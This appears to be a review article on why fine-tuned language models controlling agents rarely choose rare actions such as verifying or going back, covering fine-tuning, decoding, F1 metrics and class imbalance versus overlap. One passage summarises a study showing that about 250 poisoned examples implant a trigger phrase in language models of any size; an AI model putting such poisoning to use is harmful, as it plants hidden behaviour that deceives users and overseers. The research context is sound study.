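# Rare action classes in fine-tuning data: why language models miss them

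## Next-action prediction and the scores used to judge it

Next-action prediction is the task of choosing, from a fixed list, the step a software system should take next. Developers now often use language models for this task. For example, a system that answers hard questions from a collection of documents has to search, pick out facts, perhaps check them, and eventually stop and write the answer. Before each step, a language model acting as the system's controller receives a description of the task so far and names one action, which ordinary code then carries out. Each entry on the list is an action class. Some classes come up at almost every step and others once in a hundred steps. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task may handle the common classes well and almost never choose a rare one correctly, yet still have a good overall score.

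Missing rare actions matters because many of them exist to stop an error before it spreads, such as verifying a result, asking the user for a missing detail, declining a task, handing it to a person or going back to an earlier step. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) borrows the term "epistemic actions" from cognitive science for steps that improve the evidence behind the next choice but may do nothing to complete the task. Agents that use tools tend to invent a missing detail when they should ask for it, according to earlier work summarised in *AgentAbstain* (2026). Agents can also overuse these actions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) notes that agents spread errors at scale if they never hand over doubtful cases, but save nobody any work if they hand over every case. In its model, if a wrong decision is four times as bad as a handover, the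 agent should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. An agent therefore has to take rare actions at the right moments, which is harder than taking them more often. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), planning agents were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that changed the best plan than similar facts that did not.

### Learning from a stronger model's recordings

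In *The Fellowship of the Query*, Al-Maamari, Zerhoudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to control the search process for answering questions that require combining facts from several documents. The models choose among seven actions: decompose (split the question into parts), search, reformulate (reword a query), extract (record a fact from a document), synthesize (combine facts), verify (check progress) and finish. At each step, the model receives the question, the record of earlier steps and the evidence found so far. It outputs JSON, a text format that programs can parse, with one field for the action and others for details such as the search terms.

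Training a controller this way takes thousands of situations, each labeled with the right action. The labels usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher. Researchers record every step the teacher takes on many tasks, and each recorded sequence of actions is a teacher trajectory. Al-Maamari and colleagues had Qwen 3-Next 80B, a much larger model than the ones they were training, attempt 5,000 questions, and they kept 1,490 of the trajectories. Of the rest, 2,298 had answers that didn't match the known answer, and the others were duplicates, repeated the same searches or failed checks on whether they were grounded in the evidence.

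One trajectory yields many training examples. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes the procedure for a different agent. The input for step *i* is the query plus everything that happened up to step *i* − 1, and the target output is the teacher's thought and action at step *i*. Al-Maamari and colleagues split their 1,490 trajectories into 16,488 steps, about eleven per trajectory. They trained on 13,194 of these and held back 1,646 for the final test, and no question appears in both sets.

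The correct answer in such a dataset is whatever the teacher did. Al-Maamari and colleagues acknowledge that a trajectory that ended in the right answer may contain unnecessary steps, and that another route might have worked as well. A model that departs from the teacher is therefore marked wrong even when its own choice was sensible. The examples also reproduce the teacher's habits, including how often it took each action. Search makes up 40.1 per cent of the training steps here and verify 1.2 per cent. Sometimes the structure of the task alone produces the imbalance. In the report-writing agent of *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), a complete trajectory has one opening action, one closing action, several that expand the plan, and many that search or write. Collecting more trajectories of that kind leaves the proportions unchanged, and discarding the failed ones does not necessarily correct the imbalance,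 as *The Pensieve Paradigm* notes of its own data.

The output can be a number instead of a block of JSON. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that picks one of 21 tools for repairing faulty descriptions of planning problems. They numbered the tools from 0 to 20 and made sure that each number is a single token, the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that a language model reads and writes. They kept a trajectory only if an external program confirmed that the final plan worked, which is a stricter filter than comparison with a stored answer.

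### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

With the examples in hand, the usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a pretrained model to reproduce example outputs. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the example. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with input *x* and target output *y* is

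$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the target tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over all the examples. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a common fine-tuning tool, the loss by default covers only the output when the data are pairs of prompt and completion, so the model isn't trained to predict its own input. The formula counts every example equally, so in the search controller's data, roughly 33 searches contribute to the weight updates for every verification.

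Al-Maamari and colleagues did not retrain the whole of each model. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin ones, so that the model computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 64,000 numbers and keeps the original 4 million fixed. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable weights to as little as 0.01 per cent of the total.

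Thinking Machines, an AI company, found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, even with the same number of trained weights. Al-Maamari and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, at rank 16, so their controllers may perform somewhat worse than the same data would allow. However, the company measured average loss on general instruction and reasoning data, which cannot show whether rare outputs are affected more than common ones.

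### Turning probabilities into an action

A trained model assigns probabilities, and a rule then uses them to choose one action. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, describe the two basic rules. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is chosen about one time in five.

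Developers usually adjust sampling with a number called the temperature. A model first computes a raw score for each token, its logit, and the probabilities come from the logits. As Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the formula, token *i* with logit $z_i$ has at temperature *T* the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, a lower one shifts probability towards the strongest candidates, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding instead.

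Suppose a controller in a given situation assigns a probability of 0.5 to search, 0.3 to finish and 0.2 to verify, and each action name is one token. Under greedy decoding, the system searches every time. Under sampling, it verifies 20 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and about 15 per cent at temperature 0.7. Al-Maamari and colleagues used greedy decoding to test single actions and sampling at temperature 0.7 to run the whole search system. The same weights can therefore produce different verification rates in the two tests.

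### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The simplest score for a controller is accuracy, the fraction of all decisions in which it chose the correct action. The other common scores look at one action class at a time. Take verify. A true positive (TP) is a case where verify was correct and the model chose it. A false positive (FP) is a case where the model chose verify and something else was correct. In a false negative (FN), verify was correct and the model chose something else. From these counts come

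$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of the cases calling for verify in which the model chose it. Precision is the share of the model's choices of verify that were correct. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

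F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

The support of a class is the number of test examples whose correct answer is that class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so each class counts equally regardless of support. Weighted F1 weights each class's score by its support. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) compared language models at sorting software requirements into types and reported only macro-F1 in the main text. The classes varied greatly in size, and accuracy and weighted F1 both give more weight to the largest ones.

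An invented example shows the difference. A controller with three actions makes 1,000 decisions, and verify is the correct action in 10 of them. The table is a confusion matrix, where each row holds the cases in which one action was correct and the columns show which action the model chose.

| Correct action | Chose search | Chose finish | Chose verify | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 550 | 50 | 0 | 600 |
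| finish | 40 | 350 | 0 | 390 |
| verify | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total chosen | 593 | 407 | 0 | 1,000 |

The model was right 550 + 350 = 900 times, an accuracy of 90 per cent, and it never once chose to verify. The scores for each class are:

| Action | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 550/593 = 0.927 | 550/600 = 0.917 | 0.922 |
| finish | 350/407 = 0.860 | 350/390 = 0.897 | 0.878 |
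| verify | 0/0 | 0/10 = 0 | 0 |

Weighted F1 is 0.896, almost the same as the accuracy, because verify carries one per cent of the weight. Macro-F1 is 0.600. If the model had got all ten verify cases right and everything else had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 91 per cent, weighted F1 0.910 and macro-F1 0.937. Macro-F1 changes this much because of ten decisions out of a thousand, so it is sensitive to rare actions but also somewhat unstable when the test contains few of them.

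Precision for verify is 0/0 in the table, which is undefined, because the model never chose verify. Software usually prints a number anyway. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, a standard scoring function in Python, returns 0 and raises a warning by default. F1 is defined here, since its second form gives 0/10, which is 0. It is undefined only for a class that is never the correct action and that the model never chooses.

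The precision function in tidymodels, a family of R packages, instead leaves a class out of the average when its precision is undefined, also with a warning. On the invented decisions above, precision averaged over the classes is 0.596 with scikit-learn's default and 0.894 with the tidymodels function. Someone who compares two published figures without knowing which convention each one uses could mistake that gap for a difference between models.

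A printed precision of 0 can also mean that the model did choose the action and was wrong every time. If the model in the example had mistaken five of the 50 searches for verify instead of finish, accuracy would still be 90 per cent. Verify would have a true precision of 0/5, and its recall and F1 would still be 0, so scikit-learn would print the same three zeros as before. The two cases differ in the total at the foot of the verify column, which is 0 when the model never chooses verify and 5 when it chooses verify at the wrong moments.

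## What makes an action rare: share, count and overlap

The invented controller above failed on an action that made up one per cent of its decisions. Researchers usually describe rare actions with a percentage like this, but two other quantities also affect whether a model can learn an action. An action's training share is the fraction of training examples whose correct answer is that action. Its training count is the number of such examples. Its overlap is how closely the situations that call for it resemble those that call for a common action.

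### Separating share, count and overlap

Suppose verify is the correct answer in 1 per cent of a million training examples. The data then includes 10,000 situations that call for verification, probably enough to cover most of the forms they take. If a small team has only 80 examples and verify is correct in 10 per cent of them, the share is ten times as high, but the data includes only eight such situations.

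Eight examples can easily mislead. If a warning sign, such as two documents that disagree, appears in 60 per cent of all situations that call for verification, a random eight of those situations will typically include three to six with the sign, while in a random 10,000 the proportion will almost always fall within about one percentage point of 60. Eight examples may still teach a pretrained language model more than this arithmetic suggests, because its earlier training already connects the word "verify" with checking something.

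Share and count are easy to confuse because they move together when the dataset's size is fixed. Weiss and Provost (2011) studied this situation for classification trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. They asked what proportion each class should have if a developer can afford only *n* training examples. Each example added to the rare class then raises its count and its share and removes one example of the common class, so an experimenter can't tell which change caused an improvement. To separate them, the experimenter has to hold the count fixed while changing the amount of other data, or hold the share fixed while changing the size of the whole dataset.

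Overlap can differ even when share and count are identical. Suppose "enter password" and "verify" are each correct in 1,000 of 100,000 examples. "Enter password" is correct exactly when the screen shows a login form, and a model could learn that rule from far fewer than 1,000 examples. "Verify" is correct when the evidence collected so far is not quite sufficient, and those situations look much like the ones where the right action is to search again or finish.

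Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how share and overlap combine. For a rare action *r*, a common action *c* and an input *x*,

$$\frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(x \mid r)}{P(x \mid c)}$$

The left side is the odds of the rare action against the common one, given the input. On the right, *P(r)/P(c)* is the ratio of their shares of the training data. The next fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such an input occurs when the rare action is correct with how often it occurs when the common action is correct. Overlap is high if the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for most inputs. Count doesn't appear because the formula describes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. A real model estimates the likelihood ratio less accurately when the count is low.

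Suppose a controller has only two actions, search and verify, and verify has a share of 1 per cent, so the odds of verify start at 1 to 99. A sign that appears in 90 per cent of the verify cases and 0.1 per cent of the search cases multiplies those odds by 900, which gives verify a probability of about 90 per cent. A vaguer sign, present in 60 per cent of the verify cases and 20 per cent of the search cases, multiplies the odds by only 3, which gives verify a probability of about 3 per cent. With the vaguer sign, even a perfect model would search under greedy decoding, and more examples in the same proportions would not change its choice. If the two actions had equal shares, the same sign would give verify a probability of 75 per cent.

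### Action distributions in phone and web agents

Some of the most detailed published counts are for agents that operate phones and websites. The appendix to *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists how often each action occurs in several datasets of phone use. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,572 actions by agents working on 1,756 tasks in business software such as customer databases and help desks. The table gives each action's percentage of all actions, and a dash means that the dataset's list doesn't include that action.

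| Action | AMEX (full dataset) | AndroidControl (test split) | GUI-Odyssey (test split) | EntWorld (agents' own runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 64.11 | 50.81 | 65.05 | 74.5 |
| Scroll | 19.71 | 12.13 | 9.39 | 1.8 |
| Type | 6.25 | 6.33 | 10.58 | 7.9 |
| Finish the task | 7.31 | 15.45 | 6.37 | 11.4 |
| Declare the task impossible | 0.57 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Go back | 0.35 | 3.43 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
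| Go to the home screen | 0.03 | – | 7.59 | – |
| Long press | – | 0.09 | 0.36 | – |
| Hover | – | – | – | 1.0 |

Only the AMEX column describes data that either study used to train a model. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning on 3,000 steps drawn at random from AMEX. The sample kept the dataset's proportions but cut every count by a factor of about 13. The full dataset has 135 examples of going back and 13 of going to the home screen, so a random 3,000 steps should contain about ten examples of going back and one of going home. There is roughly a one in three chance that such a sample contains no example of going home.

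The EntWorld figures record what agents chose, which may differ from what was correct. The agents went back 28 times in 11,572 actions, but the counts don't show how often they should have. The tasks may seldom have required it, or the agents may have carried on after wrong turns. Mo and colleagues describe one run in which GPT-4.1 misread the task and then repeated the same instruction until it hit a limit on identical commands. The agents used a stop action only 1,315 times in 1,756 tasks, so about a quarter of the runs never reached one. In 2.9 per cent of the entries, the agent produced no valid action.

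An action's share can also differ widely between datasets that cover the same kind of device. Going to the home screen accounts for 0.03 per cent of the steps in AMEX and 7.59 per cent in GUI-Odyssey, over 200 times as much. GUI-Odyssey's tasks run across several apps, and going through the home screen is a natural way to switch between them. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent on perhaps a single example of this action, then tested it on GUI-Odyssey, where it needed the action about once every 13 steps. AMEX has no wait action, although waiting is the correct answer in 5.7 per cent of AndroidControl's test steps.

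### How an action becomes rare

Some actions are rare because they happen only once per task. An AMEX trajectory has about 13 actions and ends once, when the agent either finishes or declares the task impossible. These two endings together make up 7.9 per cent of the steps. This share falls as tasks get longer. In *UI-Copilot*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a phone agent on two benchmarks whose reference solutions average 8.4 and 36.2 steps. One finishing step per task would be 12 per cent of the shorter solutions and less than 3 per cent of the longer ones. In tasks of more than 100 steps, the share would fall below one per cent, but a developer with 10,000 completed trajectories would still have 10,000 examples of finishing.

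Tasks also differ in how often they call for help. Lu and colleagues trained an agent that could ask a second model to look something up in its history or do a calculation. It did so about 6 per cent of the time on the benchmark with shorter tasks and nearly 13 per cent on the one with longer, harder tasks. The researchers set the proportions in the training data for this choice themselves, using 350 queries that needed no help, 170 that needed a lookup and 80 that needed a calculation.

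The search controller's teacher seldom used the verify action. A strong teacher may need some actions less often than its student will. A large model that rarely makes mistakes on a certain kind of question gains little from checking its work, so its trajectories will contain few checks. A smaller model trained on them will probably make more mistakes but learn to check just as seldom.

Filters then change the proportions again. The search controller and Mo and colleagues' agent were both trained only on successful trajectories, but some rare actions occur mainly when something has gone wrong. For example, 1,000 trajectories of ten steps each might include 100 with one step back after a wrong turn. If 30 per cent of those 100 succeed and 80 per cent of the others do, the filter keeps 750 trajectories, of which 30 include a step back. The count of steps back falls from 100 to 30, and their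 share of all steps falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

A filter can also raise an action's share. Suppose the 100 trajectories include a verification instead, and 95 per cent of them succeed, against 60 per cent of the rest. The share of verify would then rise from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. Whether a filter keeps actions that end a task without an answer, such as declining it or declaring it impossible, depends on how the developer defines success. If the filter keeps only trajectories that match a stored answer, and "impossible" is never a stored answer, it removes all of these examples.

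### Does imbalance or overlap do the harm?

Long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, machine learning researchers disagreed about which of these properties makes a class hard to learn. In *The Class Imbalance Problem*, Japkowicz set out to show by experiment that class imbalance hinders standard classifiers, or at least neural networks. On this view, uneven proportions are themselves the problem, and a developer should even them out.

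Prati, Batista and Monard (2004), in *Class Imbalances versus Class Overlapping*, questioned whether imbalance itself causes poor performance. If the examples of two classes lie far apart, a classifier can draw a boundary between them whether the smaller class holds half of the examples or one per cent. If the classes overlap, the region they share contains mostly examples of the larger class, and a classifier trained to minimize errors will assign the whole region to that class. In a later summary of this work, *Balancing Strategies and Class Overlapping*, the same researchers wrote that imbalance alone does not cause the loss of performance, which also depends on the degree of overlap. In *A Study of the Behavior of Several Methods for Balancing Machine Learning Training Data* (2004), they concluded that imbalance does not systematically harm learning, and that the problem seems to come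 from having too few examples of the smaller class together with complications such as overlap.

Both sides accept that imbalanced data often go with poor results on the smaller class, but they disagree about whether imbalance alone is enough to cause those results. Bayes' rule supports Prati and colleagues, because a large enough likelihood ratio outweighs almost any difference in shares. But the evidence from that period is narrow. *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* (2022), a critical review, agrees that imbalance alone cannot explain the loss, but points out that several of the studies, including that of Prati and colleagues, tested only a single classifier. The kinds of data also varied considerably between studies. A result for decision trees may not carry over to a language model pretrained on a large part of the internet.

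In *CoCo-Agent*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2024) trained two phone agents on the same five collections of tasks. The baseline received the goal and a screenshot. CoCo-Agent also received a text list of the items on the screen and a record of earlier actions, and it wrote its actions in a form closer to ordinary language. In the collection about installing apps, pressing enter made up 0.81 per cent of the actions. The baseline got 12.7 per cent of these cases right, and CoCo-Agent got 68.5 per cent right.

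Overlap in the input is a likely reason for the gap between the two models, since the action's share and count were the same for both. A screenshot of a half-filled search box looks much the same whether the next step is to type more or to press enter, and a record of what the agent has just typed helps to tell the two apart. But the comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

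Going back remained hard even for CoCo-Agent, which got only 15.3 per cent of the cases right in the collection of general tasks. Going back made up 1.17 per cent of the actions there, a larger share than pressing enter had among the installation tasks, yet CoCo-Agent was more accurate at pressing enter. The models trained on all five collections together, so their training shares differ from these.

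Some action classes overlap because several actions can be right in the same situation, which then appears in the data under several labels. After typing a query, for instance, a person can press enter, tap the magnifying glass or tap a suggestion, and all of these lead to the search results. More examples can teach a model how often people press enter at that point, but not which option a particular person picked. Ma and colleagues examined the first 500 general test cases and found that CoCo-Agent's choice differed from the label in 118. Of those choices, 54 contradicted the recorded task and the other 64 were consistent with the user's goal.

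A more recent paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), separates the effects of count and share. About 250 examples taught language models of different sizes to react to a distinctive phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. The number of examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

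This pattern is expected when a cue overlaps with almost nothing else in the data, because the likelihood ratio is then so large that the share hardly matters. It suggests that a developer can add common examples without causing the model to miss a rare action, provided that something in the input clearly marks the situations that call for it. The number 250 is not a target for an action such as verify, because Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, and judging that evidence is too thin is more complex than reacting to a phrase.

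### What "under one per cent" predicts

The number of examples behind a share below one per cent depends on the size of the dataset. Fine-tuning sets for agents are often small, and in a small set a low share also means a low count. Below one per cent means fewer than 30 examples in the 3,000 steps that Zhou and colleagues used, and fewer than 132 in the 13,194 steps used to train the search controller. In sets of this size, a low share is a reasonable warning that the model may not have seen enough examples. In a set of a million examples, it could mean nearly 10,000 cases, and if the model still fails, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason.

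At any dataset size, the lower an action's share, the stronger the evidence must be before that action becomes the most probable choice. If an action makes up one per cent of the examples and a single common action makes up the rest, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rare action must exceed 99. A login form can provide evidence that strong, but a vague sense that something is missing usually can't. Developers can therefore expect a model trained on plenty of data to handle a rare action when the cue is clear, but almost never to choose it under greedy decoding when the cue is ambiguous.

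An action's share of the training data doesn't predict how often users will need it, as the home screen figures from AMEX and GUI-Odyssey show. Logs of an agent's own behaviour can't be used to measure that need either, unless somebody checks which actions would have been correct. Overlap is even harder to measure because action counts don't capture it. A rough test is to hide the labels and ask people who know the task to choose the next step from the same input the model receives. If they can't tell the verify cases from the search cases, the input probably lacks the information needed to decide, and more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

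## Fine-tuned models tested on rare actions

A fine-tuned model should almost never choose an action under greedy decoding if the action is rare in the training data and the cue for it is ambiguous. Few researchers have measured how often this happens. Papers on next-action prediction usually report one or two scores averaged over all actions, and those that score rare actions separately tend to have few test cases. The most direct evidence comes from five studies from 2025 and 2026, which cover steps in a document search, actions on a phone, the choice of software tools, the sorting of email and the rating of cyber threats. The model never found the rare class in many runs, though it found every case in one. Two of the studies also show the failure in classes that make up about a tenth of the data or more.

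### Verify in a search controller

The best-documented rare action is verify, one of seven actions available to a search controller. The teacher chose it in 1.2 per cent of the 13,194 training steps (about 158 examples) and in 17 of the 1,646 test steps. Al-Maamari and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 350 million and 3 billion weights on the training steps. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical classifier, on the words in each input. The table shows some of their results. Its top row is calculated from the share of search in the test set, 42.5 per cent.

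| Model | Training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "search" | none | 0.425 | 0.085 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | none | 0.440 | 0.174 |
| Logistic regression | word weights | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| Granite 4.0 350M | SFT | 0.659 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | SFT | 0.718 | 0.606 |
| Ministral 3B | SFT | 0.750 | 0.644 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | SFT | 0.758 | 0.654 |
| Ministral 3B | as a classifier | 0.786 | 0.633 |

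Fine-tuning improved the models considerably. Before fine-tuning, Granite 4.1 3B was right barely more often than a program that always searches. After fine-tuning, it had the highest macro-F1 in the comparison, but that score was still 0.10 below its accuracy, which suggests that it handled the less common actions worse than the common ones.

The two Ministral rows compare an SFT version, which wrote out the whole action as JSON, with a classifier version, which only had to pick one of seven labels. The classifier was more accurate, getting about 60 more test steps right, but its macro-F1 was lower. Its F1 must have been lower for at least one action, most likely an uncommon one.

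Al-Maamari and colleagues write that verify "remains difficult in all settings" and call it unreliable, but they don't report precision, recall or F1 for verify alone. Its F1 can't be calculated from the averages either. With a macro-F1 of 0.654 over seven actions, verify could have an F1 of 0 if the other six averaged 0.76, or 0.5 if they averaged 0.68. The study therefore shows that the models were poor at choosing verify, but not that they almost never chose it correctly.

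The researchers also varied the amount of training data for Granite 4.1 3B. Macro-F1 was 0.6489 with 3,000 steps, 0.6625 with 12,000 and 0.6536 with all 13,194. If the sample of 3,000 kept the original proportions, it contained about 36 verify examples, so the full set had more than four times as many. But the sum of the seven actions' F1 scores rose by only about 0.03 from the 3,000-step sample to the full set. Accuracy kept rising slightly, so the common actions probably didn't get worse, which leaves little room for a large gain on verify.

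More examples in the same proportions therefore seem to have done little for the rare action, as one would expect if the main problem were overlap or a low share. However, with only 17 verify decisions, a single one can shift macro-F1 by about 0.01. Training seven separate yes/no models, one per action, didn't solve the problem either, because they missed more cases of several uncommon or easily confused actions.

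### Going back, deleting and sending

Phone agents let researchers study several rare actions at once. In *FedMobileAgent*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on records of phone use that stay on each user's device, with a model instead of a person describing each task. They simulated the users with public datasets, including AndroidControl. Most of their experiments started from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Given only the overall goal of a task, this model got 28 per cent of the steps right before fine-tuning and 54 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 tasks with descriptions written by people.

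The study lists nine actions for AndroidControl and also compares accuracy for each one. Accuracy was particularly high for typing text and "extremely low" for going to the home screen and going back. Those two actions take no target or text, so an error on them usually means that the model chose a different action, whereas a tap can be wrong just because it lands in the wrong place. Of the actions the study examined, going to the home screen and going back come closest to the near-zero accuracy that the general claim predicts.

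Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the cause is too few training examples, since the two actions make up a small fraction of the data. They didn't test this, and there is some reason to doubt it. In Zhou and colleagues' count of AndroidControl's test steps, typing was less than twice as common as going back, yet their results were at opposite ends of the range.

This difference may arise partly because typing has a clearer cue than going back. An agent usually types just after tapping a text field, when the screen shows a cursor or a keyboard. A page that the user is about to go back from can look much like a page on the way to the goal. CoCo-Agent had similar trouble with going back.

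However, some agents handle uncommon actions fairly well. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that a group of less common actions, including asking the user and long press, made up about a fifth of one agent's original data. When its developers scored individual steps, the reward for these actions was 16.8 per cent lower than for frequent ones. The developers attribute the gap to limited coverage in the training data, the same explanation that Wang, Yu and colleagues give. The figure covers the whole group, though, so a very rare action within it could have done much worse.

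The same kind of omission can occur without a language model. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that carries out tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, music, notes and phone functions. The agent used GPT-5.4 to shortlist the tools a task might need. The researchers replaced this step with a set of decision trees trained on 605 successful runs, with the tools used in each run as the correct answers. Depending on the app, the first nine tools on the new shortlist included an average of 92 to 100 per cent of the tools used in the task's successful run.

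Levy and colleagues then examined 40 tasks in which the shortlist differed from the tools used in the recorded run. They cut each list to the number of tools the run had used, which is a strict test. In 62 per cent of the errors the missing tool was optional, because another tool on the list could do the same job. In 31 per cent the classifier had ranked a very similar tool higher. The remaining 7 per cent were genuine omissions, probably about three cases. One shortlist for a task that required sending an email had tools for drafting the message and attaching a file but not for sending it. Another let the agent view and change alarms when the task was to delete them. A third had tools for viewing orders and checking on returns but none for starting a return.

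Levy and colleagues trace these omissions to the logs, in which deleting and creating are less common than reading and updating. The trees learned from an existing agent's runs, so they inherited its proportions of these actions, as the search controller inherited its teacher's. The 7 per cent is a fraction of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier missed a delete tool when a task needed one. The omissions were also inconsistent. In another task, which involved returning everything in three orders, the classifier ranked the tool for starting a return among its top three.

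These results suggest that the failure can occur without a language model. They also show that the actions at risk, such as sending, deleting and returning, are often the ones that complete a task, whereas reading tools come up in almost every task.

### Offers and spam in one person's inbox

Of the five studies, only *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) gives a separate score for the rarest classes in every run. Lucca fine-tuned models to answer five questions about each email in a single inbox: what type of message it is, how urgent it is, whether it needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours and whether it is noise. The last three answers trigger the steps of a personal email agent, so the task is close to next-action prediction. The models were two versions of Tev1, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Tev1 is a type of model that takes a question with a fixed list of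 options and gives a probability for each one.

The inbox provided 722 labeled emails in Italian and English. Lucca set aside 135 for the test and drew training sets of 50 to 587 emails from the rest. Offers and spam were very rare. The full training pool contained seven offers (1.2 per cent) and eight spam emails (1.4 per cent), and the test contained one offer and two spam emails. Before fine-tuning any model in the main study, Lucca recorded five predictions, including that no system would reach an F1 of 0.3 on either rare type.

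The smaller model had 12 training runs and the larger one had six. Each run used one of two random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes an experiment's random choices, which here included the choice of emails for the smaller training sets. The table gives each run's F1 on spam.

| Model and seed | 50 emails | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, seed 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
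| 0.8B, seed 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4B, seed 7 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4B, seed 11 | – | 0.67 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.67 |

On offers, one of 18 runs scored 0.40 and the other 17 scored 0. Across both types, seven of the 36 scores reached 0.3, which disproved the prediction, and the other 29 were exactly 0. This is the most direct evidence of near-zero performance in the five studies.

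The scores above zero are less impressive than they look, because the test included only one offer and two spam emails. An F1 of 0.40 on offers means that the model labeled four emails as offers and was right about one. An F1 of 0.67 on spam could mean that the model found one spam email and labeled no other emails as spam, or that it found both and wrongly labeled two others as spam. All 18 runs were tested on these same three emails, so the scores show how much results vary between training runs but very little about how well the models would do on other spam or offers.

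The larger model seems to have been better at finding spam. At the three training sizes tested on both models, it found spam in four of six runs, while the smaller model did so in one of six. The seed also mattered, since the smaller model trained on the full pool of 587 emails found spam with one seed but not the other. In one run, the larger model found spam after training on only 100 emails, which probably included just one or two spam messages, so it must have relied largely on what it had learned about spam before fine-tuning.

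Lucca also trained a logistic regression on the words and letter sequences in each email. It never predicted either rare type in any run, although its training gave rarer classes more weight. That weighting offsets a class's low share of the data, but the model still had only seven offers and eight spam emails to learn from, so the result fits a shortage of examples. The result for offers is somewhat uncertain, because a test set with a single offer can't distinguish a classifier that never recognises offers from one that recognises some of them. In an earlier trial that tested on all 722 emails in turn, a similar logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.36 on offers.

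### Rare answers well above one per cent

A similar failure occurs in a much larger class, emails that need a reply. These made up 16 of the 135 test emails, or about 12 per cent. A program that always answers no would have an accuracy of 0.881 and a macro-F1 of 0.469. The table compares this baseline with Lucca's results, which are averaged over the two seeds where training was involved.

| Training emails | 0.8B accuracy | 0.8B macro-F1 | 4B accuracy | 4B macro-F1 | Logistic regression macro-F1 |
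|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.456 | 0.859 | 0.703 | – |
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.881 | 0.521 | 0.703 |
| 200 | 0.889 | 0.565 | – | – | 0.794 |
| 300 | 0.889 | 0.579 | – | – | 0.763 |
| 400 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.878 | 0.515 | 0.816 |
| 587 | 0.915 | 0.779 | 0.904 | 0.648 | 0.903 |

When trained on 100 or 400 emails, the smaller model scored exactly the same as the program that always answers no, so it almost certainly missed all 16 test emails that needed a reply. If the training emails resembled the test emails, nearly 50 of the 400 needed a reply. The model did not improve steadily with more training data. It did somewhat better with 200 and 300 emails than with 400, and its macro-F1 jumped to 0.779 with the full 587.

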